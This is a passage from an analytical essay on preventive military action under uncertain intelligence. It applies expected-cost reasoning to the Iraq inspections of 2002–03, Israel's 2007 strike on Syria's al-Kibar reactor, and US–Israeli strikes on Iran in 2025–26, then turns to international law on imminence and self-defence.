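The dollar figures also leave out Iraqi deaths. Suppose the only aim were to save lives, the chance of a real threat was 20 percent, and war would prevent 80 percent of the harm from that threat. A war that killed 280,000 people would then save lives on balance only if a real threat, left alone, would have killed more than 1.75 million people on average. Davis, Murphy and Topel thought more Iraqis would probably die under continued containment than in a war. If so, only war deaths beyond the number expected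 under containment should count against the invasion. The Marginal Revolution post likewise suggests that Iraq's civil war might have happened eventually anyway. Either point could greatly reduce the number of deaths that count against the war, but both depend on guesses about what would have happened in Iraq without the invasion.

### Waiting as a third choice

A government can usually look more closely before it decides whether to attack or leave the threat alone. Suppose the original costs apply and the government puts the probability of a weapons program at 15 percent. That is above the 9 percent threshold, so attacking is the better choice under the formula. Attacking now has an expected cost of 2.03, and never attacking has one of 3.

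Now suppose the government can send inspectors first and attack only if they report a program. They would catch 80 percent of real programs, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of innocent states. There is a 2 percent chance that a real program finishes its weapon while they are looking, in which case the government suffers the full harm of 20. Attacking a real program costs 5 (1 for the operation and 4 for the harm it fails to prevent), and attacking an innocent state costs 1.5. The expected cost of inspecting first is then:

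- **If there is a program:** 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20) = 8.24
- **If there is none:** 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15
- **Overall:** 0.15 × 8.24 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 1.36

Inspecting first has a third less expected loss than attacking now. Inspectors may miss a real program or run out of time, which adds about 0.49 to the expected loss. But inspecting first avoids nine in ten of the attacks on innocent states, which reduces the expected loss by about 1.15.

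Waiting is worse than attacking now only if the chance that the weapon is finished in the meantime exceeds about 39 percent. Attacking today can therefore be a mistake even when the probability of a threat is above the government's threshold.

Inspection is useful only if its result could change the decision. Here it could, because a positive report would raise the probability from 15 percent to 59 percent and a clean one would lower it to 4 percent, below the threshold. If the government had started at 60 percent, a clean report would leave it at 25 percent and it would attack anyway. Ignoring the small risk of delay, inspectors this accurate can affect the decision only when the initial probability is between about 1 percent and 31 percent. This is the middle range in which Pauker and Kassirer advise doctors to order a test.

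The upper limit rises with the government's estimate of the war's cost, from 31 percent at $125 billion to about 70 percent at $630 billion. A government that underestimates the cost of war will therefore underestimate the value of inspections, because it would be ready to attack whatever the inspectors found.

The same reasoning applies to Davis, Murphy and Topel's 2003 comparison of immediate war with containment until the regime changed. They left out a third option, which was to contain Iraq for one more year and then decide again. On their figures, a year of containment cost at most $19 billion, and postponing a $125 billion war would have saved about $2.5 billion in interest. Waiting would have been worth the money if there was more than a 14 percent chance of learning during that year that the war was unnecessary and that containment could end too.

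### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and started work on the 27th. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the commission that inspected for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was responsible for the nuclear inspections.

Both sides could find support in their first substantial reports to the Security Council, on 27 January. Blix said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted, even then, that it had to disarm. He said it was letting inspectors into sites promptly but was not resolving old questions about anthrax and nerve agent. ElBaradei said that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, and asked for a few more months, which he called an investment in peace.

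By 14 February Blix's inspectors had made more than 400 visits to over 300 sites, all without notice. They had found no chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of empty munitions. They had also found that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the 150 kilometers the UN allowed. Iraq began destroying these missiles on 1 March, and Blix told the Council on 7 March that 34 had been destroyed.

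On the same day, ElBaradei reported that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges, and that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger were not authentic. These had been two of the main pieces of evidence for a nuclear weapons program. After three months of inspections, he had found no plausible sign of one. Blix said that verifying the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years, if Iraq cooperated. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

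These reports should have changed the nuclear estimate much more than the biological one. A nuclear program needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and unusual equipment, while one person could hide a few containers of anthrax in a garden. The inspectors were therefore best at checking for nuclear weapons, which would have done the most harm. Suppose they would have found 90 percent of nuclear programs but only 30 percent of biological stocks, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent for each. If both probabilities began at 50 percent, a clean report would reduce the nuclear one to 10 percent and the biological one only to about 44 percent.

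They also learned about the reliability of the intelligence. Blix later said that his teams had gone to many sites suggested by intelligence agencies, found anything in only three cases, and never found weapons of mass destruction. Finding nothing in a randomly chosen building provides little evidence about a whole country, but finding nothing in one that an agency recommended is also evidence against the agency's source and should lower confidence in that source's other reports.

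With several more months, the inspectors could have interviewed more scientists and tested the soil where Iraq said it had poured away its anthrax in 1991. They might have confirmed roughly how much it had destroyed. They could not have shown that nothing remained, and a government that started at 90 percent would have needed more than one clean report. Three independent clean reports, each as reliable as the inspection in the example, would have lowered 90 percent to just under 9 percent. But the inspections were unlikely to be independent, because whatever hid a weapon from the first would probably hide it from the next.

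The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Iraq posed no imminent threat in March 2003, that containment could have continued for some time, and that most of the Security Council wanted the inspections to go on. It acknowledged that military action might have become necessary later.

### The case against more time

Rumsfeld's objection to waiting for a smoking gun is in effect a claim that the danger of delay was large. In the example, that danger would have to exceed 39 percent. American intelligence agencies, which overstated the threat in their October 2002 estimate, expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. They thought it could have one within a year only if it obtained weapon-grade material from abroad. With chemical and biological weapons, the danger was that Iraq might use them or give them away during the delay, because the governments believed it already had them.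 But Tenet had told the Senate in October 2002 that Saddam seemed, for the time being, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, and that he would become much less restrained if he thought an American attack was inevitable.

**Troop readiness** was a more practical concern. Well over 200,000 American and British troops were in the region by March. Commanders did not want them to fight through an Iraqi summer in heavy chemical-protection suits, so a delay of a few months could easily have become a delay until autumn. The summer was a reason not to attack in July, but it was no reason to choose March over October. Keeping an army waiting is expensive, and tired soldiers fight less well. In the example, however, inspecting first is cheaper by 0.66 of the cost of the war, so waiting would be worthwhile unless it cost more than that. On the 2003 estimate of $125 billion for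 the war, that is more than $80 billion.

**Concealment** is the most serious objection. If the inspectors would catch only half of real programs instead of 80 percent, inspecting first has the same expected cost as attacking now. If they would catch fewer than half, its expected cost is higher. Iraq had hidden a biological program from inspectors until 1995, so in early 2003 it was reasonable to fear a low detection rate for anthrax, though much less so for a nuclear program. But if inspectors were likely to miss the weapons, an invading army might also fail to find them before someone carried them off, which lowers e and makes attacking less attractive too.

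**Fading pressure** worried both supporters and opponents of inspections. Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only when an army was gathering on its border, and Blix acknowledged that outside pressure had produced much of the cooperation he got. If the troops went home, Iraq might stop cooperating, and governments might not be willing to send them back. In the example, waiting would be the worse choice only if there were more than about a 40 percent chance that the government would be unable to attack afterward, even if the inspectors found a program. That chance seems too high for 2003, because the discovery of a weapon would probably have made a coalition easier to assemble.

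The objections are stronger together than separately, since a long wait could weaken the army, give Iraq time to hide things and divide the allies. Suppose delay raises the cost of a later attack by half and lowers the share of harm it prevents from 80 percent to 70, and inspectors catch 70 percent of programs instead of 80. Inspecting first then has a cost of 1.88, still slightly less than the 2.03 for attacking now. With somewhat more pessimistic numbers, attacking now would have the lower cost. The case for waiting in March 2003 was therefore good but not overwhelming for someone who accepted the low early estimates of the war's cost, and very strong for someone who took Nordhaus's bad case seriously.

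### How officials respond to stated odds

How analysts express the odds may also affect whether officials choose to wait. Many intelligence professionals have resisted giving numbers, partly because they fear that a figure like 15 percent sounds more scientific than it is and may tempt leaders into rash decisions. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using survey experiments on national security professionals. Participants judged hypothetical proposals for risky action, with the chances given in either numbers or words.

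The fear was misplaced for people reading the estimates. Participants who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action, and more open to gathering more information, than those who saw words. One possible reason is that a phrase like "serious possibility" lets readers who favor an attack supply a high probability of their own, as Kent's colleagues did in 1951. A number makes the chance of being wrong hard to overlook. But asking for more information has no downside in a survey, and Bush and Blair were deciding with an army already in the desert.

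When participants judged probabilities themselves, stating them as numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. An overconfident analyst might say 40 percent when the evidence supports 25. That is above the 31 percent limit in the example, so a government that believed the estimate would see no point in sending inspectors.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) use "responsiveness" to mean how far an estimate is likely to change as new information comes in. It is the part of analytic confidence that bears most directly on waiting, and two estimates of 15 percent can differ completely in their responsiveness. If inspectors could soon report, the government in the example should wait, at an expected cost of 1.36. If no new information will ever arrive, it should attack now, at an expected cost of 2.03, because waiting would only give the weapon time to appear.

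In the first experiment, responsiveness to new information, the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion each had a separate effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with little forecasting experience could tell the three apart when they made their own political predictions. Analysts could therefore report responsiveness separately, and leaders could probably use it. In the October 2002 estimate, analysts instead expressed "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. With that phrase they conveyed how sure they were, but not how much a few months of inspections ought to change their judgment.

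## Capability, intent and what exactly must be believed

American analysts could be highly confident that Iraq had chemical weapons and still know little about what Saddam would do with them. The sentence "they are building a weapon" also combines several claims, and a government may have excellent evidence for one and almost none for another.

### Four links

A preventive attack averts a catastrophe only if four things are true:

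1. **Capability:** the state has the materials, equipment and people it would need.
2. **Program:** it has an organized effort to make a weapon.
3. **Decision:** its leaders have decided to finish one.
4. **Use:** once they had the weapon, they would use it or pass it to someone who would.

Suppose each of the four claims is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it. The chance that the state has both the capability and a program is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The chance that its leaders have also decided to build is 34 percent. The catastrophe requires all four claims to hold, and the chance of that is 24 percent, even though each claim is more likely than not given the ones before it.

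A government that acts on capability alone does not have to argue about the other three claims. Its arithmetic is still correct if it lowers H, the harm of a neglected threat, to the average across all states with the capability. But the decision can still depend on which claim the government chooses to act on. Suppose that the weapon would do harm of 20 if used and none otherwise, and that an attack does harm of 1 and prevents 80 percent of the weapon's harm. Let B, the extra harm of attacking an innocent state, be 5.

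| What counts as a real threat | Probability | Average harm if real | Harm an attack is expected to prevent | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 70% | 6.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Program | 49% | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Decision | 34% | 14.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Use | 24% | 20.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The expected benefit is the same in every row, because a broader definition of the threat makes it more likely but less harmful on average. The expected harm from a false alarm differs because the definition also determines which states count as innocent. On the same evidence, the government should attack if capability alone makes a state guilty, but wait if the state must also have decided to build. With B at 0.5, attacking would be the better choice in all four rows, so the definition matters most to a government that takes the harm of a false alarm seriously.

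If the government forgot to lower H and combined the 70 percent chance of capability with the full harm of use, an attack would seem to prevent 11.2 units of harm, almost three times the correct figure.

Breaking a claim into links can also make a threat seem less likely than it is. Leaders who have already paid for a secret weapons program are more likely than other leaders to finish the weapon, so the probability of each link has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier links are true. One fact can also support several links. A hidden reactor with no power lines, for example, is evidence of both capability and intent.

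The links need careful wording. Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, distinguishes a state that would launch nuclear weapons from one that would use them for protection while it carried out terrorist or other hostile operations. Counting the second kind of state makes the fourth link more probable but lowers the average harm.

The word "program" is also ambiguous. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official said a nuclear weapons program has three parts, which are obtaining the fissile material, designing the warhead and building something to deliver it. He complained that the press had misunderstood the 2007 American estimate on Iran, since Iran was known to have halted only the warhead design.

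### Syria, 2007

In April 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. They seemed to show a nearly finished nuclear reactor. American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor, and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program.

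US intelligence officials believed that Syria's reactor was meant for a weapons program, although they had only low confidence in that judgment. "We believe it," one official told reporters at the 2008 briefing, and a colleague explained that the rating reflected how little direct evidence they had. They had reached their conclusion by elimination. The reactor would produce plutonium, had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, and they could think of no other reason for Syria to accept the expense and political risk. But they had not found a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. CIA Director Michael Hayden also could not find the team that would assemble a warhead, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, taken from a history of the raid.

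Officials had seriously tried to find another explanation for the evidence of a reactor, and failed. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how they gave the data to two independent teams and told one to prove that the building was a reactor and the other to prove that it was something else. The second team considered a chemical weapons plant, a rocket project and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative it could find was a fake reactor. The exercise left little doubt about the first link but added almost nothing on the third.

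Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted the United States to destroy the site. Bush writes in his memoir *Decision Points*, as reported in AFP's *Bush says resisted Israeli pressure to bomb Syria site* (2010), that American aircraft could easily have done it, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". He told Olmert he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". He proposed exposing the reactor and pressing Syria to give it up, backed by the threat of force. Olmert called the reactor an "existential" problem for Israel, and on 6 September Israeli aircraft destroyed it.

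The two leaders had much the same evidence but required different things of it. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, recalls Olmert saying that Israel could not live with a Syrian nuclear reactor, in a passage quoted in Power Line's *Bombing the Syrian reactor* (2013). On that view the first link was enough. Bush wanted the second as well. (Abrams also disputes Bush's account of how Olmert first raised the matter, so the quotations in the memoir may not be exact.)

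The two men also faced different stakes. Suppose both thought a weapons program was 80 percent likely. A Syrian bomb threatened Israel far more than the United States, so let H be 50 for Israel and 5 for the United States. Israel also had much to fear from a war because, according to Ynet's account of Hayden's recollections, Syrian missiles with chemical warheads could reach the whole country. With K at 5, B at 1 and 80 percent of the harm prevented, Israel's threshold is 6/41, or about 15 percent. The United States was already fighting in Iraq and had recently been wrong about an Arab country's weapons. With K and B both at 3, its threshold is 6/7, or about 86 percent, so a probability of 80 percent would justify a strike by Israel but not by the United States.

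It is hard to tell which difference mattered more to Bush. In his memoir he stresses the missing evidence. Zenko, who interviewed senior officials, writes that Bush's main worry was the risk to American interests if he attacked another Muslim country. *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), by Abrams, Cohen, Edelman and a fourth official, all of whom took part in the discussions, reports that Bush's advisers had few doubts about what the reactor was for and argued mainly over what to do about it. If so, Bush wanted evidence that his agencies could defend in public, rather than more certainty about the reactor's purpose, because a second mistaken attack would have damaged the country's credibility much more than the first.

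*Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes a Bob Woodward article reporting that Hayden later told others he had kept to the facts but deliberately arranged his presentation to discourage an attack, because the intelligence was weak. He may have been right to oppose the attack, but an analyst who chooses his emphasis with the decision in mind has started to set the threshold for acting as well as estimate the probability.

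Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control specialist who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, could not see why the failure to find a reprocessing plant had reassured anyone. The agencies might not have known where it was. If they had only a 30 percent chance of finding such a plant when Syria had a weapons program, failing to find one should lower an 80 percent estimate that the program existed to about 74 percent. Syria might also not have built the plant yet, since there would be nothing to reprocess until the reactor had run for a while.

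The best argument for acting on the early link was the timetable. American officials thought the reactor could start at any time, and bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material. Waiting for proof of a weapons program could therefore have meant losing the chance to strike safely. Abrams and colleagues make the general point that foolproof evidence usually becomes available only when it is too late.

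After the raid, Syria demolished and buried what was left of the building. The White House (2008) said that this cover-up reinforced its confidence that the reactor had not been for peaceful purposes. The cover-up was weak evidence, because a government caught with any undeclared reactor would have a reason to hide it. The secrecy during construction is stronger evidence because, as Abrams and colleagues point out, Syria could have built a civilian power plant openly, under international inspection.

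### Iran in 2025 and 2026

American agencies believed Syria had a weapons program but couldn't demonstrate it. In Iran's case, they believed before both wars that the country's leaders had not decided to build a weapon.

In March 2025, three months before the first strikes, Gabbard told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program suspended in 2003. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said on 19 June, while the strikes were under way, that the agency had found "no indication of an active, systematic plan to build a weapon". *Bombs that pushed Iran across the rubicon*, published in the Tehran Times, reports both statements. The newspaper is close to the Iranian state and has an interest in repeating them, but neither official spoke for Iran.

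Shortly before the war of 2026, American and Israeli intelligence agencies had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or taken concrete steps toward a warhead, according to a New York Times report summarized by TRT World. They also believed that much of Iran's enriched uranium was still buried under the sites bombed in June.

Gabbard's statement in March 2026 that Iran had "maintained intent" does not necessarily contradict this, because a government can want a bomb for twenty years without ever ordering one built.

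Leaders justified the attacks mainly by citing Iran's capabilities and insisting that it must never have nuclear weapons. "Iran can never be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon," Vice President JD Vance wrote on 2 March 2026, adding that this was the goal of the operation. A White House spokeswoman had said much the same before the war. These statements express an aim that would apply equally whether a country had a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of building a bomb. President Trump later cited both capability and intent, saying in September that Iran had "wanted nuclear weapons" and had been "very close to obtaining it", according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

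How close Iran is to a nuclear weapon depends on how long it would need to build one if it decided to. Before June 2025, the American estimate was three to six months, according to Ynet, and after the June strikes it was about nine months to a year. The estimate had not changed two months into the 2026 war.

A short enough timetable can justify acting on capability alone. Suppose the United States would take two months to discover an Iranian decision to build a weapon, and another month to organize an attack. Waiting for evidence of that decision would leave no margin if Iran needed only three months to build, but six months if it needed nine. The argument therefore had some force in June 2025 and should have had less in February 2026.

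However, the June strikes also made Iran harder to monitor. The IAEA lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. If the United States consequently needed eight months instead of two to detect a decision to build a bomb, a nine-month timetable would again leave no margin. An attack on capability can therefore increase both the time a rival needs to build a bomb and the time needed to detect its decision to do so.

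The unchanged estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon weakens the nuclear case for the 2026 war. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry, and much of the uranium probably lay too deep for American bombs. Judged by that estimate alone, e (the share of harm that action prevents) was close to zero after two months, and the threshold formula never justifies an attack when e is zero. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that destroying air defenses had still reduced the nuclear threat, because Iran would be less able to protect its sites if it ever rushed to build a bomb. David Albright, the former inspector who coauthored the study of Pakistan's nuclear scientists, said that the killing of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. An estimate of the time to a weapon would not necessarily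 reflect either effect, and the war had other aims.

### Whether the attacks created the intent

On 24 July 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted a nuclear warhead. American and Israeli strikes had killed his father and predecessor on the first day of the war. According to Ynet's summary of the report, *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), the officials believed that he did not share his father's reluctance. They thought he saw little value in a crude device that would be hard to put on a missile, and wanted a warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile.

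The officials cautioned that much of the intelligence about his views dated from before the war. He was wounded in the attack that killed his father, had not appeared in public since, and had never publicly called for a bomb. The report was about what he wanted, so it is relevant to the third link but does not establish it. It also appeared on the day Trump met his advisers to discuss escalating the war, and the newspaper noted that such a conclusion could be another justification for escalation.

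If the intelligence is right, it complicates the claim that the war produced the intent. A man who already wanted a bomb before the strikes of February 2026 did not get the idea from them, though he may have got it from those of June 2025. The February attack removed Ali Khamenei, who had forbidden nuclear weapons in a fatwa, or religious ruling. In March, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that he expected no significant change of policy, but that fatwas depend on the jurist who issues them and that he did not yet know the new leader's view.

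The mood among other Iranian politicians has shifted more visibly. In October 2025, after the first strikes, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Ali Khamenei and a former defense minister, said on television that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*. A year later, members of parliament were openly calling for one. Sharifi, in *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, quotes one who argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of a weapons program and might as well have the weapons. On 12 November 2026, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, said that reviewing Iran's military doctrine and its membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran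 should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

Some of this began before the attacks. In 2024 Kamal Kharazi, another adviser to Ali Khamenei, said Iran might review its doctrine if it faced an existential threat. Opinion is also divided. Mohammad Mokhber, who advises the new leader, said in October 2026 that a country with the Strait of Hormuz does not need an atomic bomb. Others warned that Iran's enemies would discover an attempt to build one and strike before Iran could finish it. In early November the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that nobody had yet decided to change the doctrine.

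The attacks have therefore probably made Iran more likely to decide to build a bomb, but there is no public evidence that it has decided to. Even without a decision, a higher chance of one can cancel the benefit of an attack. Suppose that without the strikes there had been a 10 percent chance that Iran would try to build a bomb and a 90 percent chance that it would succeed if it tried, which gives a 9 percent chance of a bomb. If the strikes cut the chance of success to 60 percent but raised the chance of an attempt to 15 percent, the chance of a bomb would still be 9 percent. If they doubled the chance of an attempt, it would be 12 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but a government cannot judge the benefit of an attack from the damage to centrifuges alone, because the attack may also change the chance that Iran tries to build a bomb.

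By late November, Trump was considering new strikes in early 2027. Israeli defense officials thought the threat was still taking shape and saw no immediate need to act, according to Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment*.

### What has predicted attacks

Governments that attack nuclear sites have tended to do so because of which state owns them. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, another country's nuclear facilities. They compared these cases statistically with the many in which nobody considered an attack. An attack was more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if the suspected state was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. A version of the paper published by Harvard's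 Belfer Center adds that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code and got the same result for previous violent conflict. That confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases, which are few. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts just over a dozen occasions since 1941 when anyone targeted nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons.

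A government knows all three predictors before it has any intelligence about a reactor. They help it judge whether the owner would use the weapon (the fourth link) and how much harm it would do, but they give little evidence of whether the owner has decided to build one. The pattern fits 2007, when Israel had fought several wars with Syria and the United States had fought none. It also fits RAND's observation that leaders judge remote threats by the type of regime rather than by a particular rival's plans.

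A government can reasonably fear an old enemy's reactor more than a friend's. But hostility changes slowly and is high for every enemy, so a government that relies on it as evidence will find the fourth link convincing in nearly every case it considers. Attackers seemed indifferent to retaliation, perhaps because they thought a hostile bomb would do so much harm that the burden of a war hardly mattered, or perhaps because they underestimated that burden, as American officials did with Iraq.

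### Limits on capability

One way to avoid judging a rival's intent is to forbid capabilities. The 2015 nuclear agreement did this to some extent, limiting Iran's nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief.

A government can easily deny wanting a bomb, but it can't easily fake the dismantling of a plant that inspectors can visit. Capability also changes more slowly than intent. A leader can change his mind overnight, or die and be replaced by a successor with different views, but a new enrichment plant takes years to build. A limit on capability therefore gives some protection if intent changes. It also means the accuser doesn't have to prove motives, which was the weakest part of the cases against Syria and Iran.

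The main objection to capability limits is that innocent states may cross them too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a country may enrich uranium without planning a bomb. The number of innocent states that cross a limit depends on where it is set. Typical nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to about 4 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Suppose 2 percent of suspected states are planning a bomb. If the limit is 5 percent enrichment, perhaps all of them would cross it, but so might 30 percent of the others. The chance that a state over the limit is planning a bomb would then be only about 6 percent, below the 9 percent threshold in the running example. If the limit is 60 percent enrichment, and 90 percent of the states planning a bomb but only 2 percent of the others would cross it, the chance is about 48 percent.

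The higher limit is much fairer, but it gives less warning, because a state with uranium at 60 percent has already done most of the work of reaching 90. A government can partly avoid this choice by attaching different penalties to different limits. Crossing the lower limit might lead to more inspections, which do little harm to an innocent state. The government would use force only if the state crossed the higher limit, and preferably only with some evidence about the later links as well.

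Limits also work only where someone can see whether a state has crossed them. American satellites had photographed the plain building that housed the al-Kibar reactor, but the images did not reveal its purpose. Iran's capability has become harder to see since inspectors lost access to the sites that the United States and Israel bombed. In November 2026 Grossi said that his agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The same newspaper reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, had found a large tunnel complex under construction between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought that the complex might be for missiles or other major weapons, but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. The same is true of almost any guarded tunnel in Iran, so a government that attacked on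 that basis would again be acting on suspicion alone.

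## Evidence standards in international law and ethics

A government that attacks on suspicion needs a legal justification, even if its calculations favor attacking. The United Nations Charter of 1945, which nearly every state has joined, prohibits a state from using force against another unless the Security Council authorizes it or the state is defending itself against an armed attack. A state that claims self-defense must explain itself to the Council, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the burden of doing so "unequivocally falls on the state using force".

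The Security Council had placed a different burden on Iraq, requiring it to account for its weapons, but the two rules are compatible. If the evidence is inconclusive, a suspected state may face more inspections or sanctions, but not an invasion.

Most international lawyers accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Their usual test of how imminent the attack must be comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain in the 1840s.

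### The *Caroline* test

On the night of 29 December 1837, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River into New York and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been carrying arms and supplies to rebels against the Canadian government. Probably one American died. Britain claimed self-defense. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied in a letter to the British minister in Washington that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Kearley writes in *Raising the Caroline* that it has become commonplace to trace the modern rule to this letter. In 1842 a new British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test, though he and Webster never agreed on whether the raid had met it.

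Lawyers now cite Webster's words as the classic definition of imminence. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted in Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), likewise recognizes a right to respond to imminent attacks. But the Caroline raid was a poor example of striking first, and the British had no need to guess what the rebels intended. According to a history by Craig Forcese, which Waxman (2018) reviews in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, the rebels had already occupied Canadian territory and had been shelling the mainland for weeks.

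The affair also shows that a small operation can risk a war. In the autumn of 1841, General Winfield Scott put the chance of another war between the two countries at 50 percent. Forcese thinks that may be much too high, but for a raid on one boat, even a 5 percent chance of war would have been a large part of K, the cost of acting.

### Imminence as a rule about evidence

Webster's test concerns time, but it also screens out weak evidence. An army that is about to attack has to move troops, issue ammunition and fuel its aircraft, and it rarely does all of this for any other reason. Suppose a rival makes such preparations before 60 percent of its attacks, but in only 0.5 percent of comparable periods when it plans no attack. The preparations have a likelihood ratio of 120 and raise a 2 percent suspicion to about 71 percent. Buying equipment that could serve either a power station or a bomb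 might have a ratio of 3, which would raise a 2 percent suspicion to only about 6 percent.

By the time an attack is close, the rival's leaders have probably made their decision, so there is less left to predict. Waiting also has little value. In the earlier inspections example, attacking at once was better only if the chance of the weapon being finished in the meantime exceeded about 39 percent. When an attack is due tomorrow, that chance is well above 39 percent. "No choice of means" therefore excludes cases in which a government could still learn something useful by waiting.

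Troops massing on a border can be misleading evidence of a planned attack. The standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt. Israel said that year that it had convincing intelligence that Egypt was about to attack. O'Connell (2002), in *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense*, argues that Israel acted on less than convincing evidence. She cites a 1968 report in *Le Monde* that General Yitzhak Rabin, who had commanded Israel's forces, did not think Egypt's president had wanted war.

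A hidden weapon creates the opposite problem. If only one in ten covert attacks would produce visible preparations in time, a government that waits to see preparations will miss the other nine. Seeing none should hardly reassure it, since that would lower a 10 percent suspicion only to about 9 percent.

The Bush administration made this objection in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It wrote that jurists had usually looked for a "visible mobilization" of forces, whereas terrorists and rogue states would rely on weapons that could be "easily concealed, delivered covertly, and used without warning" (quoted in Williams, Lyons and Neuwirth, *Preemption in the 21st Century*). It therefore proposed to adapt the concept of imminent threat to what such enemies could do and wanted to do. It claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's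 attack" (quoted in Joyner, 2009, *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation*).

Uncertainty about when and where an attack will happen is different from uncertainty about whether anyone will attack at all. The Strategy's wording fits the first kind well. Police who have a gang's plans for a robbery, but not the date, have strong evidence without imminence. The wording is much less suited to a government that may never decide to use its weapons, yet the administration applied the doctrine to such a government. Brookings (2016) describes the doctrine as the basis for the decision, six months later, to invade Iraq over weapons that "might someday" be used against the United States or given to terrorists.

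The Strategy also says that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction. A larger H does lower the threshold, but dropping the requirement of visible preparations does not replace the evidence those preparations would have provided.

The State Department's legal adviser, William Taft, seems to have wanted a stricter rule. In a November 2002 memorandum, he allowed preemption only after peaceful remedies had failed and "in the face of overwhelming evidence of an imminent threat". He proposed interpreting imminence as urgency rather than timing. The following year, he and a colleague defended the invasion of Iraq in a law journal, citing the country's past conduct, its pursuit of weapons and earlier Security Council resolutions. Williams and colleagues observe that the article does not clearly address imminence.

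### Waxman on uncertain intelligence

Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction*, assumes that intelligence on hidden weapons will remain uncertain and asks which legal rule works best under that uncertainty. He compares three schools of thought.

On the traditional view, only the Security Council may authorize force against a state acquiring such weapons, unless there is a specific threat of imminent attack. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* describes a stricter reading, which allows no self-defense until an attack has occurred. Supporters of this reading fear replacing a clear rule with a vague one, and want the Council to judge threats before they materialize. According to Joyner, a UN panel took a similar position in 2004, saying that anyone with "good arguments for preventive military action, with good evidence to support them"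 should take them to the Council.

Under this rule, individual governments do not need to choose a threshold for distant threats, because they may not act on their own estimates. The Council must choose instead, and its members have no better intelligence and still need some idea of what good evidence is. Waxman makes this point to argue that his project matters even to people who accept the traditional view.

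The "unilateralist" school holds that states have a broader right of preemptive self-defense. Under this view, each government applies its own threshold to its own estimate of the threat, and no outside party has to review either before the government goes to war.

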